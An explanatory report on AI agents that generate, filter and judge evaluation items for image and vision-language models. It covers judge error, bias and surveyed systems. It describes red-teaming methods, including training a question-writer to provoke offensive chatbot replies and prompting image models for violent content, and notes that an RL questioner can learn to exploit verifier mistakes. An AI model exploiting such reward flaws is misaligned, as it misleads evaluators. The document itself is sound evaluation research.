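# Evaluations whose test prompts and images are written and sorted by AI agents

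## What does it mean for an AI agent to build an evaluation?

An evaluation of an AI system is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the system's responses. Developers, governments and outside researchers run evaluations to compare models and to find out how often a model does something it should not. People used to write the tasks and grade most of the answers themselves, but AI models now do a growing share of both. Some research groups now hand nearly all of the work to an agent, which is a model that works in a loop, uses tools such as an image generator, and chooses its next step based on the results so far.

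### What an evaluation consists of

The basic unit of an evaluation is the test item, which *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) defines as an individual question or problem. An item may also include an image and an expected answer. The model or system being tested is called the target. Each item goes to the target, and the target's output gets a label such as "correct" or "unsafe". The score summarizes these labels, usually as the share of outputs with a given label.

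Evaluation software is divided the same way. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source framework, an evaluation has a dataset of items, a "solver" that gives each item to the model, and a scorer. In one sample item, Chloe moves a pair of boots while Jackson is out of the room, and the question is where the boots were at the beginning. The dataset stores the answer, "bathtub", next to the question. Confusingly, Inspect's documentation calls this stored answer, rather than the model, the "target".

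*Open Evaluation Agent* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses symbols to describe the structure of an evaluation for image models. A test case *c*, usually a text prompt, goes into the image model *G*, which returns a picture *v* = *G*(*c*). An evaluation function *e* then takes the picture and the prompt and returns a result, *y* = *e*(*v*, *c*). In a conventional benchmark, people fix the prompts and functions before anything runs, but in this system a language model chooses both during the evaluation. It writes a few prompts, looks at the results and decides what to try next. Only *G* and the user's plain-language request come from outside the system.

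An agent can do most of the jobs. It can write the prompts, and it can make the test images when the target's task is to read images rather than draw them. A model that writes prompts or makes images is called the generator. An agent can also do triage, which means sorting at scale by discarding bad items and classifying the target's outputs or flagging them for review. A model that labels or scores an item or output is called a judge. One model may fill all these roles, or several may share them. At a minimum, people still choose the question the evaluation is meant to answer. The Network advises evaluators to decide what they want to measure, and why, before they develop or run an evaluation.

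### An example, from prompt to score

A company about to release a text-to-image model might give its content rules to an AI agent and ask how often the model breaks them. The rules might forbid graphic violence, such as open wounds or a killing in close-up, but allow a boxing match or a cavalry charge in the style of a history painting.

The agent begins by listing kinds of violence and ways of asking for them. It then writes prompts, some of which ask for gore outright, some of which set it in a film scene or a medical lecture, and some of which are innocent requests that might still produce violent pictures. It drafts more than it needs and throws out near-duplicates and prompts that make no sense, until 10,000 remain. Each prompt goes to the target, which either refuses or returns a picture. The agent, acting as the judge, compares each picture with the rules and labels it safe or unsafe.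 A refusal counts as safe. The agent labels 800 results unsafe, and the company records a score of 8%. The company's staff have read perhaps fifty of the prompts and looked at about as many pictures.

Companies already publish figures of roughly this kind. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports the results of an automated evaluation using prompts that the company designed to draw out forbidden images. In the violence and gore category, 83.1% of prompts to one of the two new models ended in a safe image. The safety system blocked another 16.3%, and 0.64% produced an unsafe image that would have reached the user. OpenAI does not say whether people or a model wrote the prompts. It warns that the figures do not show how often such prompts arise in ordinary use, and that the automatic labels may contain errors. Such errors matter more for small figures like the 0.64%.

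### Three measures of a judge

To find out how good the agent's labels are, the company has to compare them with labels from people. Suppose its staff pick out 100 of the pictures, making sure that plenty of them are violent, and label them by hand without seeing the agent's verdicts. Items with labels from both people and the judge form a calibration set. The counts might look like this:

| | Agent flags the picture | Agent leaves it unflagged | Total |
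|---|---|---|---|
| People say unsafe | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| People say safe | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge flags. In this table, 40 pictures are unsafe and the agent flagged 32 of them, so its sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the judge does not flag. The agent left 57 of the 60 safe pictures unflagged, so its specificity is 95%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases. Of the 35 pictures that the agent flagged, 32 are unsafe, so its precision is 91%.

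These measures come from medicine, where precision is called positive predictive value. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as generally stable for a given test, whereas predictive values change with how common the disease is. If the same agent sorts 100 pictures of which only 20 are unsafe, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it will flag 16 of the unsafe pictures and 4 of the 80 safe ones. Precision drops from 91% to 80% only because unsafe pictures are rarer. High precision on a calibration set full of gore is therefore weak evidence of high precision in a run where gore is rare.

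*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies sensitivity and specificity to AI judges in general. Its "case" is a correct answer, so sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, whereas in the violence example the case is an unsafe picture. The paper takes the human label as the truth and assumes that people either agree or have a procedure for settling disputes. But two careful people can disagree about whether a painting of a battlefield is gory, and then some of the judge's "errors" are disagreements about the rule.

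### Random error and bias

A score can be wrong in two ways. One is random error, which comes from chance in which prompts were drawn. Another batch from the same source would have given a slightly different score. Random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. For a true flagging rate of *p* and *n* independent items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Random error could easily shift a score of 8% from 100 items by five points in either direction, but would shift the same score from 10,000 items by only about half a point.

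Bias shifts the result in the same direction every time, and adding test items doesn't reduce it. Suppose the target is perfect and never draws anything violent. A judge with the specificity in the table will still flag about 500 of 10,000 safe pictures, for a score of 5%. With 100,000 pictures it will flag about 5,000, and the score will still be 5%, so the larger test only increases confidence in the wrong number. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that the raw score estimates the probability that the judge gives a positive label, which differs from the true rate unless the judge is perfect. (Errors in opposite directions can cancel, but only by luck.) Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge that marks every answer correct, so that every model scores 100%.

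The distinction between random error and bias matters more for evaluations that agents build than for older ones, because the main attraction of agents is that they produce items at low cost. Adding items drives random error towards zero but doesn't reduce bias, which can come from the choice of prompts as well as from the judge. If the agent never thinks to request violence in the form of a comic strip, another 10,000 of its prompts may well not include that request either.

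### From hand-written tests to agents

A person has thought about each hand-written test, but such tests are slow to produce. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed in *Beyond Accuracy* that writing tests from scratch takes a lot of creativity and effort, and often yields sets that are expensive or cover little. They proposed using templates. A person writes a sentence with blanks for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, then lists a few words for each blank, and a program writes out every combination, such as "I didn't love the food". Two negations, two verbs and three things give twelve sentences, all of which should count as negative. On simple negation tests of this kind, a commercial system for detecting sentiment failed 76.4% of the time. In a user study, practitioners who had the paper's tool wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many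 bugs.

With templates, a person still has to think of the sentence and the words. Ribeiro and colleagues made finding the words easier by having a language model suggest them. For the blank in "I really ___ the flight", it suggested "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the user then sorted into positive and negative.

Two years later, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave both jobs to models in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures.) Their target was a chatbot made from Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. They also used Gopher to write the tests, giving it only the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. They kept any output that contained a question mark, a crude form of triage, and collected half a million different questions, more than a team of annotators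 would have written. The chatbot answered them, and a smaller version of Gopher, which the team had trained to recognise offensive language, sorted the replies. It marked 18,444 of them (3.7%) as offensive.

In the same experiments, Perez and colleagues trained the question-writer to provoke as many offensive replies as possible. One version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it repeatedly asked the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. Paid human adversaries wrote questions that were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the untrained question-writer and at most 19% for the trained versions. The team concluded that people and models find different failures and that testers need both.

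Later work widened the range of tests and added images. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) describes pipelines that draw questions from scientific papers and others that send web agents to collect machine-learning problems from competition sites. In tests that use images, the generator can make the images shown to the target. *AutoBench-V* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses text-to-image models to make the images and vision-language models, which read both images and text, to run question-answering tests on them. *Evaluation Agent* (2024), an earlier version of the system by Tian and colleagues, tests the models that make images, with one agent planning the tests and another writing the prompts. *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model to write each prompt and score the resulting image.

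### Where the mistakes get in

In all these designs, a model can make mistakes when it creates items and when it sorts items and outputs. Perez and colleagues identified both problems in 2022. A question-writing model with biases from its training data favours some topics and groups of people over others, so the tests are less varied than one would expect from their number. A flawed classifier raises false alarms, which people can check and dismiss, but it also misses real failures. The misses are worse because nobody checks the replies that the classifier passed. Perez and colleagues add that even a clean result is evidence of low risk only for the kinds of input tested.

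Mistakes in making items can be hard to notice because a bad item often still runs. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) had agents build software-engineering benchmarks, with each item taking 36 minutes and costing 79 cents on average. When they ran existing tools on the finished items, 189 of 196 worked from start to finish. They also compared every item the agents had constructed with its source, specification and expected outcome, and 180 of 198 passed. Only 10 of 200 items from a general-purpose coding agent passed the same check. Agents can evidently build good items, but telling the two systems apart required checking the items' content.

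Sorting can also change which items the evaluation contains. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a decision to automate grading creates pressure to measure what a machine can score easily, at the expense of what the evaluators wanted to know. When an agent builds the evaluation, that pressure affects every prompt. The set can move towards items that the agent finds easy to write, read and classify, and away from what people would send. This report calls that movement agent-legible drift. In the violence example, the agent might discard a prompt in heavy slang as nonsense, or drop a blurred street scene because it cannot tell whether the stain on the pavement is blood. Both deletions look reasonable, but if the target tends to fail on exactly those prompts, the score will be too low, and nobody could tell why from the 10,000 items that remain.

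## How does an agent make and sort test prompts and images?

In the violence example, the agent wrote all its prompts before running the target. It could instead have written five, looked at the resulting pictures and used them to decide what to ask next. The stages are much the same either way. The agent splits a question into smaller topics, writes prompts, obtains images if the items need them, discards bad items, runs the target and judges its outputs. If it works in rounds, it then chooses what to test next or stops.

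### From a question to a set of prompts

Tian and colleagues divide the first two stages between two language-model agents. The Plan Agent receives a user's question about an image or video model, picks one aspect to test and explains why. The PromptGen Agent then writes a few prompts for that aspect. The first version of the system, *Evaluation Agent*, used three to nine prompts per round.

One test question was how precisely a user can specify relationships between objects. The Plan Agent started with simple arrangements of two objects, which the target mostly got right. It moved on to scenes with three or more objects, and then to strange, imaginative ones. The agent concluded that the target could handle common relationships but sometimes left out details, such as a leaf in a bird's beak or a ladder that reaches the ground.

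If an existing benchmark measures what the user wants to know, the PromptGen Agent selects prompts from it. Otherwise, the agent writes new prompts and, for each picture, questions for a vision-language model to answer. This is more flexible, but one agent then decides both what to request and what to check. If it requests a bird with a leaf in its beak but asks only whether the picture contains a bird, the evaluation won't detect a missing leaf.

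A pipeline can also start from an old test. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) refreshes MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark for vision-language models, because models may have seen a fixed test in training. The pipeline first turns MMBench into a structured description of its purpose, format and tasks, down to small ones such as reading text in a picture. For each small task, a vision-language model looks through a sample of the old items for recurring features that aren't in the task's definition. For instance, many of the questions about spatial relations use maps. Later stages use these features to keep the new items similar to the old ones. The new test therefore inherits the old one's scope, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation.

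### Finding images

MMBench-Live takes its images from the web. For each task, an agent decides whether to search particular websites, Google's image search or Flickr's stream of new photos. The Google searches cover only the past year, which makes it less likely that the target trained on the images.

Searches often return pictures that look plausible but don't suit the task, so a judge model checks the first ten results of each query and gives short reasons for its verdicts. If it accepts at least seven, the pipeline keeps the query. Otherwise a language model rewrites the query to avoid the problems the judge described. If three attempts fail, the pipeline uses the latest query, and the judge filters the results one by one.

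Liu and colleagues tested the combined effect of this feedback and the list of recurring features. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, the new images were 0.183 from the originals with both, and 0.204 without them. The gain is modest, and the same filter could cause agent-legible drift, because the judge keeps the pictures it recognises as suitable and can easily discard a good but unusual photo.

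### Generating and editing images

Existing photos differ in many ways at once. If a model recognises a teacher in a classroom but not in the street, the reason might be the room, the blackboard, the clothes or the pose. An agent with an image generator can try to change one of these at a time.

In 2024, MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, made and sorted test images to explain the behaviour of vision models and of single units ("neurons") inside them. It wrote short Python programs that retrieved the images that produced the strongest response, generated new images or edited old ones, and measured the response again. After each experiment it revised its hypothesis. People still had to steer it away from confirmation bias and from conclusions based on too few images.

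*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces a successor, SAIA, which tests its own conclusions. In one run, SAIA concluded that the target recognised teddy bears best in educational settings. A separate language model then wrote prompts for teddy bears inside and outside such settings, and an image generator made pictures from the prompts. Pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so SAIA changed its hypothesis. In tests of widely used models, SAIA found that the object detector YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

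The method's results depend on the quality of the image generator and of the agent's guesses. Li and colleagues warn that poor images of rare subjects can limit the method. A generator might also add a blackboard to every picture of a teacher, so that the agent changes two things when it meant to change one. Li and colleagues built 130 test models with known biases, some deliberately odd, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron. SAIA's descriptions predicted the behaviour of the odd models less well, probably because their biases didn't fit the patterns the underlying language model had learned.

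Such agents can also fail to finish. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that MAIA, rerun with a newer version of GPT-4o, failed at the first attempt to describe about 10 neurons from one vision model and 20 from another. Several small open models could not run MAIA properly because they lost track of the images or wrote code that didn't work.

### Checking an answer without seeing the image

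Once MMBench-Live has an image, two models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, propose candidate questions with answers. The pipeline selects the best candidate using a model's comparison and some fixed rules. Each candidate consists of a question *q*, an answer *a* and a plan *π*, which is a series of steps *o*₁, …, *o*ₖ that should lead from the image to the answer. A plan might be to find every car, identify each car's colour and compare the cars' positions.

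Specialised tools then carry out the plan by outlining objects, estimating depth, identifying colours or reading text. They return their results as text, such as a label with coordinates. Qwen3, a language model that cannot see the image, works out its own answer *â* from the question and these results. The pipeline keeps the item only if *a* = *â*.

The verifier is not shown the image because a model that sees it might make the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. A text-only verifier has to rely on the tools' output. The check should catch invented objects, wrong colours and miscounts if the tools get these right, but it cannot catch a tool error that supports the proposed answer. It is also a weak test of whether the question needs the image, since a verifier that can guess the answer from the wording may simply agree.

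Liu and colleagues analyse a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. The photo shows about twenty toy cars in a grid rotated to form a diamond, and the answer puts a yellow car and an orange car in the same "diagonal row". The tools correctly identified the cars, their colours and their positions. The verifier accepted the answer because the orange car is above and to the right of the yellow one, but in a rotated grid that direction is an ordinary row. According to Liu and colleagues, the remaining errors often come from this last step of reasoning rather than from the tools.

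Some of the published sample items show other weaknesses. One question is how many glass bottles are in a picture. The plan gives a count of eight and cites the image's title, which mentions an 8-pack, as confirmation. If the photo had shown only seven, the title would have supported the wrong answer. In two other items, the plan ends with option B as the answer, but the stored answer is A in one and D in the other, perhaps because a later step reordered the options. The stored answers look right, so these mismatches do not affect scores, but an item can evidently pass with a faulty plan.

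To measure the remaining errors, people checked the items for a random 10% of the images in each task, three times. On average, 96.06% of the answers were correct, which would leave roughly 230 wrong answers in a set of 5,900 items. These errors matter little when the models score between 74% and 83%, as they did in the paper, but they would matter a great deal when comparing two models that both score around 95%.

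An update costs about $30, or half a cent per item, and takes one to two hours. Liu and colleagues estimate that making a set of this size by hand would take one to two months and cost thousands of dollars or more. The new set also ranks models much as the old one did. Across six models, the correlation between average scores on the two versions was 0.89. The correlation for scores on individual tasks was only 0.52, so the new version is a better substitute for measuring overall performance than for measuring performance on a particular task.

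### Discarding almost everything

Su, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTVISTA*, used models mainly for filtering. They wanted realistic tasks that are hard even for agents with web search and other tools. In one task, the agent has to match a floor in a photo to a product, look up its specifications online and work out the cost for a room. They started with more than 300,000 images from public sites where people compare models, from private forums and from their annotators' daily lives, and ended up with 209 tasks.

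| Stage | Who or what sorts | What goes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Claude Opus 4, then people | Images with little detail or no need for visual reasoning | 568 candidates |
| Rewriting | Expert annotators | Candidates that do not lead to a realistic task with a definite answer | 315 tasks |
| Trial runs | Tools and two Gemini models | Tasks with unsupported answers, too little variety of tools or no need for tools | 241 tasks |
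| Final checks | Two rounds of verification | Tasks with unclear evidence, unstable answers or unrealistic steps | 209 tasks |

The first stage removed over 99.8% of the images. Claude also proposed questions for the images it kept, and experts later rewrote those questions. The figure of 568 reflects both Claude's filtering and the human screening that followed, so it does not show how many images Claude removed by itself. It also does not show how many good images were rejected, which people would have to check by reviewing a sample of the rejects.

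A task stayed in the final set only if, in the trial runs, Gemini 3 Flash used at least two types of tool on it and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not solve it without tools. This is a sensible way to find hard tasks, but different models would have produced a different set.

Each AgentVista task took about four hours to construct, or more than 800 hours in total. MMBench-Live produced 28 times as many items in an hour or two. Much of the difference in time is because people rewrote every AgentVista question and worked through the evidence for every answer. The two benchmarks also have different aims, and AgentVista's tasks are far more complex.

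### Judging the target's outputs

How hard an output is to judge depends largely on its form. MMBench-Live uses multiple-choice questions, so a program only has to compare letters. AgentVista requires a short answer, such as a number or a name, and GPT-4.1 checks whether it matches the stored answer. Generated pictures are harder to judge because there is usually no stored answer to compare them with.

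Tian and colleagues' system can score videos with tools from VBench and images with tools from T2I-CompBench, two existing benchmarks that cover qualities such as smooth motion or whether each object has the right colour. For open questions, a vision-language model answers the PromptGen Agent's questions about each picture. Both methods have gaps. *Evaluation Agent* gives the example of CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches a caption, which misses small changes such as a different number of objects. The Plan Agent works from the scores and written answers, so a judging error affects the choice of the next prompt as well as the result.

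### Choosing what to test next

In Tian and colleagues' system, the Plan Agent follows written instructions. After each round it can widen the test to other kinds of content or make the prompts harder. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) train the question-writer on the results using reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This "questioner", the only part of the system that is trained, looks at a photo and writes questions about it. The "answerer", which is the model being tested, answers them, and a "verifier" judges both.

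The questioner earns a reward when it asks a valid question that the target gets wrong, and more if the question is unlike earlier ones. Jain and colleagues write this as

*R* = *λ*₁ · (*δ*₁ + *δ*₂) · *V* · (1 − *C*) − *λ*₂ · (1 − *V*).

*V* is 1 if the verifier considers the question valid and 0 if not. A valid question is grammatical, asks one thing, depends on the image and has a clear answer. *C* is 1 if the verifier considers the target's answer correct and 0 if not. The first diversity term, *δ*₁, is higher when the question is further in meaning from earlier questions about the same image that the target got wrong. The second, *δ*₂, is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of times the question's opening words appear in a record of earlier questions. The constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the size of the reward and the penalty.

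Suppose both constants are 1. A valid question that the target gets wrong, with *δ*₁ = 0.6 and an opening that has come up three times before, earns 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85. If its opening has come up 99 times before, it earns 0.6 + 0.01 = 0.61. A question that the target answers correctly earns 0, and an invalid question earns −1.

The verifier's mistakes distort the score, as a judge's do in an ordinary evaluation, but they also lead the questioner to ask more questions of the kind that the verifier misjudges. Suppose the verifier misreads analogue clocks and marks half of the target's correct answers about them as wrong. Suppose also that the target fails on 30% of questions about road signs, and that the verifier judges those perfectly. Other things being equal, the questioner gets more reward for asking about clocks than about road signs. It will learn to ask about clocks, and the researchers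 will have a long list of failures that are actually the verifier's mistakes.

If the verifier misreads something in the same way as the target, it will mark the wrong answer correct. This is harder to notice than marking a correct answer wrong, because nothing prompts the questioner to return to the subject. Jain and colleagues' verifier and targets all came from the Qwen family of models, which makes shared mistakes more likely. They measured the final results with a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, which guards against some errors in the reported numbers but doesn't change what the questioner had already learned to ask.

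By Gemini's count, the target got 32% of an untrained questioner's valid questions wrong, compared with 48% for the trained one. People agreed with Gemini on 80% of verdicts about whether a question was valid and 75% about whether the target had failed. Because they disagreed on a quarter of the failure verdicts, both error rates are quite uncertain, though Jain and colleagues say their human study confirms the improvement.

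They also removed parts of the reward to see what each one did. Without the two diversity terms, the failure rate rose to 67%, but the questions repeated a few templates such as "How many…". Perez and colleagues had a similar problem in 2022, when the model they trained to write questions repeatedly produced questions about being invisible. With only the first diversity term, most questions still opened in the same few ways. With both terms, the questions covered 126 skills by the paper's classification, up from 108 with neither.

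The same target therefore failed on 32%, 48% or 67% of valid questions about the same 1,000 photos, depending on how the questioner worked. None of these is the target's failure rate in ordinary use. An agent that searches for failures can produce a useful list of them, but how often its questions make the target fail depends on the agent's skill as much as on the target.

### Deciding when to stop

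Tian and colleagues tell the Plan Agent, which works in rounds, to stop when it has enough evidence to answer the user and to explain why the evidence is enough. They also limit the number of rounds, because the agent sometimes repeats itself, stops too early or never stops.

*Evaluation Agent* describes problems with Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the models the team tried as the planner in 2024. When the user asked about aesthetics, the model chose a tool that measures whether the subject of a video stays consistent. In another run, its second round was identical to its first, and it often looped without producing an answer. A limit on rounds would have saved money when the model looped but would not have produced a good evaluation.

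SAIA stops when the target's average score on images that should score high is far enough above its average on images that should score low, or after ten rounds. It usually needs two to four rounds. *AnyBottle* (2026), which uses a MAIA-style agent to label visual concepts, has the agent conclude after 25 rounds and advises it to try only one to three prompts or edits at a time.

Even a sensible stopping rule can end the search too soon. Li and colleagues built five models that responded only when two attributes appeared together, such as a bench that is both wooden and on a beach, and five that responded to either attribute alone. SAIA identified both attributes in 80% of cases for the first group but only 20% for the second. They suggest that SAIA stopped once it had found one attribute. This could easily happen in a safety evaluation too. An agent that has found one way to get a violent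 picture may have a convincing answer to the user's question and no reason to look for a second.

### How much time the loop saves, and how accurate it is

Tian and colleagues compare their agent with the full benchmarks, one quality at a time. VBench uses an average of 290 videos to measure one quality of a video model, and this took 77 to 284 minutes for the four models they tested. The agent used 23 to 25 videos and took 6 to 24 minutes, less than a tenth of the time. The reduction was larger for T2I-CompBench, which needed 3,000 images and at least 141 minutes per quality, while the agent needed about 26 images and five to eight minutes.

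The agent's answers were less precise. It placed each model in one of five tiers, from "very low" to "very high", and Tian and colleagues counted how often its tier matched the benchmark's over ten trials. With GPT-4o as the planner, it chose the right tier 45% of the time on VBench and 54% on T2I-CompBench. It was within one tier 81% and 96% of the time. This looser standard is not very demanding, because an agent that always answered "moderate" would meet it 60% of the time if the true tiers were evenly spread.

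Part of the error comes from the small samples. The agent did worst on qualities where each video either passes or fails, such as whether it shows the right action. If a model's true success rate is 80%, the standard error with 24 videos is about eight percentage points, which can be enough to move the model into another tier. Tian and colleagues raised the number of prompts to 30 for two video models on four such qualities. For one model, Latte-1, the share of answers within one tier of the correct one rose from 42.5% to 65%, but the share of exact answers rose only from 25% to 27.5%.

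More prompts would not fix all of the agent's errors, because some seem to come from a bias. In ten trials with Stable Diffusion 3.0, the agent never chose the right tier for the shapes of objects, but it was within one tier in nine of them. Chance alone would probably have produced some exact matches.

These results come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer planner might do better. Tian and colleagues also trained a much smaller planner, EA-3B, on 10,042 steps from earlier evaluations, so that users don't have to pay for a commercial model. It chose the right tier 41% of the time for the four video models in its training data and 31% of the time for three others. Before training, the team removed evaluations in which the pictures or videos matched their prompts very badly, because it judged that evidence too noisy. Some of those were probably the target's worst failures, so EA-3B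 had fewer chances to learn how to respond to such failures.

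## What does this cover that hand-written tests miss?

Agents may improve coverage, meaning the range of inputs a test tries and failures it can reveal. An agent can write more items on each topic, try combinations that people hadn't thought of, and adapt the test to the target's weaknesses. The evidence for these gains varies in strength. An agent that saves time, as Tian and colleagues' did, doesn't necessarily test anything new, and many of the extra items an agent writes can turn out to be one item reworded.

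### More items on each topic

Large numbers matter most when failures are rare. If a target fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that it gets through *n* independent prompts without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated this chance for tests of different sizes:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
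|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A target that fails once in a thousand prompts would probably get through all of them without failing. Comparing two models takes more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. Few teams would write 3,700 prompts by hand for each kind of harm, but an agent can write that many.

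Testing several versions of one question can also reveal failures that someone who writes a single version could easily miss. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied details of maths problems, such as the names in them, and found that a small set of the values it tried accounted for a large share of the failures.

### Combinations nobody thought to write

People tend to test for failures they already suspect. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) used a system called MultiMon to look for unsuspected failures in CLIP. CLIP is a model that turns text and images into lists of numbers called embeddings, and many image generators of the time used it to encode the user's prompt. If CLIP gives nearly the same embedding to two prompts with different meanings, the generator receives nearly the same input for both, and at least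 one of the pictures will probably be wrong.

MultiMon compared every pair of sentences within two large collections, made up mostly of descriptions of everyday scenes. It kept the pairs that CLIP encoded similarly but a separate language model scored as different in meaning. This step didn't generate any images, so it took little enough compute to run on a huge scale. It found about 34,000 such pairs in one collection and 2.1 million in the other.

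MultiMon then gave GPT-4 the 150 pairs from each collection that CLIP confused most and asked what kinds of mistake they had in common. GPT-4 named 14, including negation, quantity ("a few" or "many" cups on a table), position, and who does what to whom (a cat chasing a dog or a dog chasing a cat). Researchers already knew of some of these weaknesses, but MultiMon found them without being told what to look for.

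Finally, GPT-4 wrote 82 new pairs for each pattern, and MultiMon checked whether CLIP confused those too. For seven of the 14 patterns, CLIP confused at least 75% of the new pairs. It confused all of the negation pairs but only 1.2% of the pairs based on words with two meanings, so a pattern can sound convincing and still predict CLIP's errors very poorly.

To test whether CLIP's mistakes led to wrong pictures, Tong and colleagues took 100 new pairs of prompts and ran each pair on one of four generators chosen at random (Midjourney 5.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion). For comparison, they also had GPT-4 name patterns and write new pairs in the same way, but starting from random pairs of captions instead of pairs CLIP had confused. Two team members labelled the pictures without knowing which method had produced the prompts. A pair counted as a failure if at least one of its two pictures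 didn't match its prompt. The failure rate was 80% for pairs based on CLIP's mistakes and only 20% for pairs based on random captions.

Some of the failures also occurred in other systems. A video generator showed a turning wind turbine when the prompt asked for one at rest, and a 3D generator produced eight chairs instead of four. Tong and colleagues also tried 27 prompts from their paper's figures on DeepFloyd, which uses a different text encoder, and on DALL-E 3, whose encoder is proprietary. About 70% failed on each. The team had chosen these prompts as good illustrations, so the failure rate is probably higher than it would be for a random sample.

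When Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 what such a model might get wrong, without showing it the collected pairs, it named only two of the 14 patterns, and only 29% of the new pairs it wrote for them confused CLIP. The choice of collection also mattered, since confusion about time showed up in only one collection and confusion about numbers only in the other. So MultiMon's coverage came largely from sentences that people had written, which GPT-4 sorted and extended. A newer model might guess more of the patterns without such data, but it could still miss most of them.

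A question-writer can also combine familiar skills in unfamiliar ways. Jain and colleagues trained one to find failures, and it produced, for example, a question about the traffic light directly to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. Answering requires finding three objects and working out two spatial relationships. Its questions covered 4,559 more combinations of skills than those of the next best method, but the exact count depends on how finely a language model divided the skills when naming them.

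### Tests that adapt to the target

The models being tested differ in their weaknesses. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, a small model got 58% of the questions about fine differences wrong, while a larger one got only 12% wrong. On questions about signs, the small model got 58% wrong and the larger one 50%. A fixed set of questions about fine differences might therefore find many errors in the small model but few in the larger one.

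The adaptive methods tested 11 skills that none of the others tested, such as spotting damage, but missed six that the others did test, including recognising clouds. The target failed about 50% of the time on the 11 skills and 28% on the six. This is expected, since a method rewarded for finding failures will spend little time on a mild weakness. An evaluator who also wants to find mild weaknesses should keep some prompts that don't adapt.

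Chen and colleagues built both a fixed and an adaptive test for image generators. In their system, MT2IE, one vision-language model writes the prompts and scores the pictures. It starts with four prompts, one about household objects or food, one about people, one about animals and one about places. It then rewrites each prompt four times, adding an object, a detail or a spatial relationship each time, which makes 20 prompts. A prompt about a mountain lake with a dock and a cabin might gain birds in the sky. To score a picture, the model answers whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, and the score is the probability it gives to "yes".

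Over the five versions, the average prompt grew from 16 words to 47, and the average score fell from 0.40 to 0.04. The later prompts were so hard that most of the generators failed completely. In the 20-prompt test, 70% of all scores from the larger of Chen and colleagues' two judges were 0.1 or lower. Scores this low do little to separate one weak generator from another.

The adaptive version chooses each rewrite according to the last score. Below 0.2 it halves the number of details, between 0.4 and 0.6 it only rephrases the prompt, and above 0.8 it adds two or more details. This kept the share of very low scores at about 30%, even when the test grew to 48 prompts. But each generator gets a different test, and a weak generator can score well on easy prompts. Chen and colleagues therefore weight each score *s* by the number of words *w* in its prompt, giving a final score of Σ*sw*/Σ*w*. A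 generator that scores 0.8 on a 10-word prompt and 0.4 on a 40-word prompt gets 0.48 instead of the plain average of 0.60. Length is a crude measure of difficulty, because a generator may well find a short prompt like "A horse riding an astronaut" harder than a long list of fruit.

### What matching an old ranking proves

Chen and colleagues used MT2IE to rank eight image models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3, SDXL, SDXL-Turbo, Flux, DeepFloyd, Playground 2.5 and PixArt-α. They compared these rankings with those from three established benchmarks: T2I-CompBench (2,100 prompts), GenAIBench (1,600) and GenEval (553). MT2IE used 20 prompts, about 1% as many as T2I-CompBench and GenAIBench and 3.6% as many as GenEval.

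The August 2026 version of the MT2IE paper uses Kendall's tau to measure how closely two rankings of models agree. Tau is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it ranges from −1 to 1. For the fixed version of MT2IE with the larger judge, tau averaged 0.63 against GenEval, 0.67 against T2I-CompBench and 0.59 against GenAIBench. Eight models make 28 pairs, so a typical run put five or six of them in the opposite order from the benchmark. The adaptive version did slightly worse, at 0.56 to 0.60, and varied more from run to run.

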